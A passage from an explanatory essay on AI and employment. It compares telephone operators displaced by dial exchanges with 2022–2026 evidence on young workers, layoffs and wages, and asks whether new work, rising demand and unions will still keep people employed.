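Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it. They became secretaries or other clerks, or went into lower-skilled service work, and some of these jobs were new. The women who were already operators fared much worse. Ten years later they were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job. Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* reports no rise in marriages or births among them, so they had not simply left to start families.

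The operators also lost bargaining power that the employment figures don't measure. In April 1919, striking operators shut down most of New England's telephone service for nearly a week and won a raise. When telephone workers struck across the country in 1947, dial equipment kept many local calls going. The women who became secretaries had jobs, but few of them could disrupt a whole region by striking.

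### AI and jobs so far

Economists have found no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and found that total employment kept growing through June 2026, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. (An exposed occupation is one with many tasks that AI can do or help with.)

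Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

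Other American data fit this pattern. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially for the young, because people take longer to find work, not because more of them lose it. In a November report summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US count 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

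The payroll evidence has weaknesses too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and that some of it began before generative AI. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies.

The strongest evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others. If AI were replacing young workers, the firms that use it should have cut back most. However, the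 records end in December 2024, before companies had agents that could do a day's work alone. A firm might also stop hiring because it expects to use AI later.

Results for American graduates conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. The Yale Budget Lab's October analysis also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that computer science graduates face a job market as hard as in a major recession. An average for all graduates could easily miss such a problem in one field.

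Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs if employers are mainly hiring less. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count omits jobs that companies leave unfilled and includes any cuts that executives wrongly blame on AI. In May 2026, companies announced a record 38,579 job cuts that they attributed to AI, but the number fell to 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would predict, though those jobs last only until construction ends.

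A loss of bargaining power might appear in pay before it appears in employment, but studies of pay also disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. The largest effects were on low-paid service workers, which is odd because AI is used mostly in offices. These workers' pay had grown unusually fast after the pandemic, and the end of that growth could explain some of the result.

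Newcomers have so far borne most of the measured loss from AI, while experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. This reverses the pattern among the operators. Experienced workers who do lose their jobs may still suffer for a long time. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that the losses were heaviest among displaced workers aged 35 and over.

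Humlum and Vestergaard cite Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. This did not happen in the first year, and the five-year period ends in 2030. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman expects AI to displace about that share of workers, mostly in the next recession, because companies have tended to delay such layoffs until downturns.

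### Whether the old reasons still hold

The failures of past forecasts are a good reason to distrust predicted dates and lists of occupations that will disappear. Forecasters repeatedly saw that a machine could do a task but underestimated how long employers would take to use it, or how many other things people could do. These failures are evidence against the AI disempowerment claim only to the extent that their causes still apply.

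The history of horses shows why a long run of failed warnings can mislead. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, although railroads had replaced them on long journeys. Trains made horses more useful because people and goods still had to get to the station. Someone who had predicted in 1850 that engines would make horses unnecessary would have seemed wrong for half a century. Then cars and tractors took over the remaining work. People differ from horses in many ways, including their ability to learn new jobs, own property and vote, but those advantages would weaken according to the disempowerment argument.

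Three things kept people employed and eventually raised their pay. The first was new kinds of work. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, according to a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues. The second was rising demand. As food and clothes became cheaper, people spent the money they saved on other things that took labor to provide. The third was unions and laws, which shortened the working week, sent children to school and gave old people pensions. These changes reduced competition for jobs and helped workers claim part of the gains.

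AI would not abolish unions or repeal laws, and people could use both to share out the remaining work, as Gorz proposed. Unions would be weaker if employers no longer needed their members, but votes might protect the laws for longer.

Demand could keep rising but create fewer jobs if machines could make whatever people wanted to buy next. Work would remain where customers insist on a person, as Imas expects. A family that saves money on software and spends it on a human music teacher creates work for the teacher. If it spends the money on an AI tutor, it creates work mainly for the people who build and power data centers, as long as machines can't do that work too.

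Of the causes of continued employment, new work is the one AI could remove most completely. Automatic telephone exchanges could connect calls but could not type letters, so young women who might once have become operators could become secretaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute continued employment in earlier waves of technology to this human ability to do many kinds of work. An AI system that can learn new tasks as quickly as people could do both the old job and the one that replaces it. For now, new tasks are still going to people. In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks without encouragement from their employers, and about 17 percent had done so where employers promoted AI. Many of these tasks consist of checking AI's output or fitting AI into existing work, which better AI may also learn to do.

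If new work stopped absorbing people, displaced workers would search longer and longer for jobs, even in a growing economy and after changing occupations. Kaymak's results are consistent with the beginning of this in exposed occupations, but the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere since April 2023 suggest that most people can still find other work.
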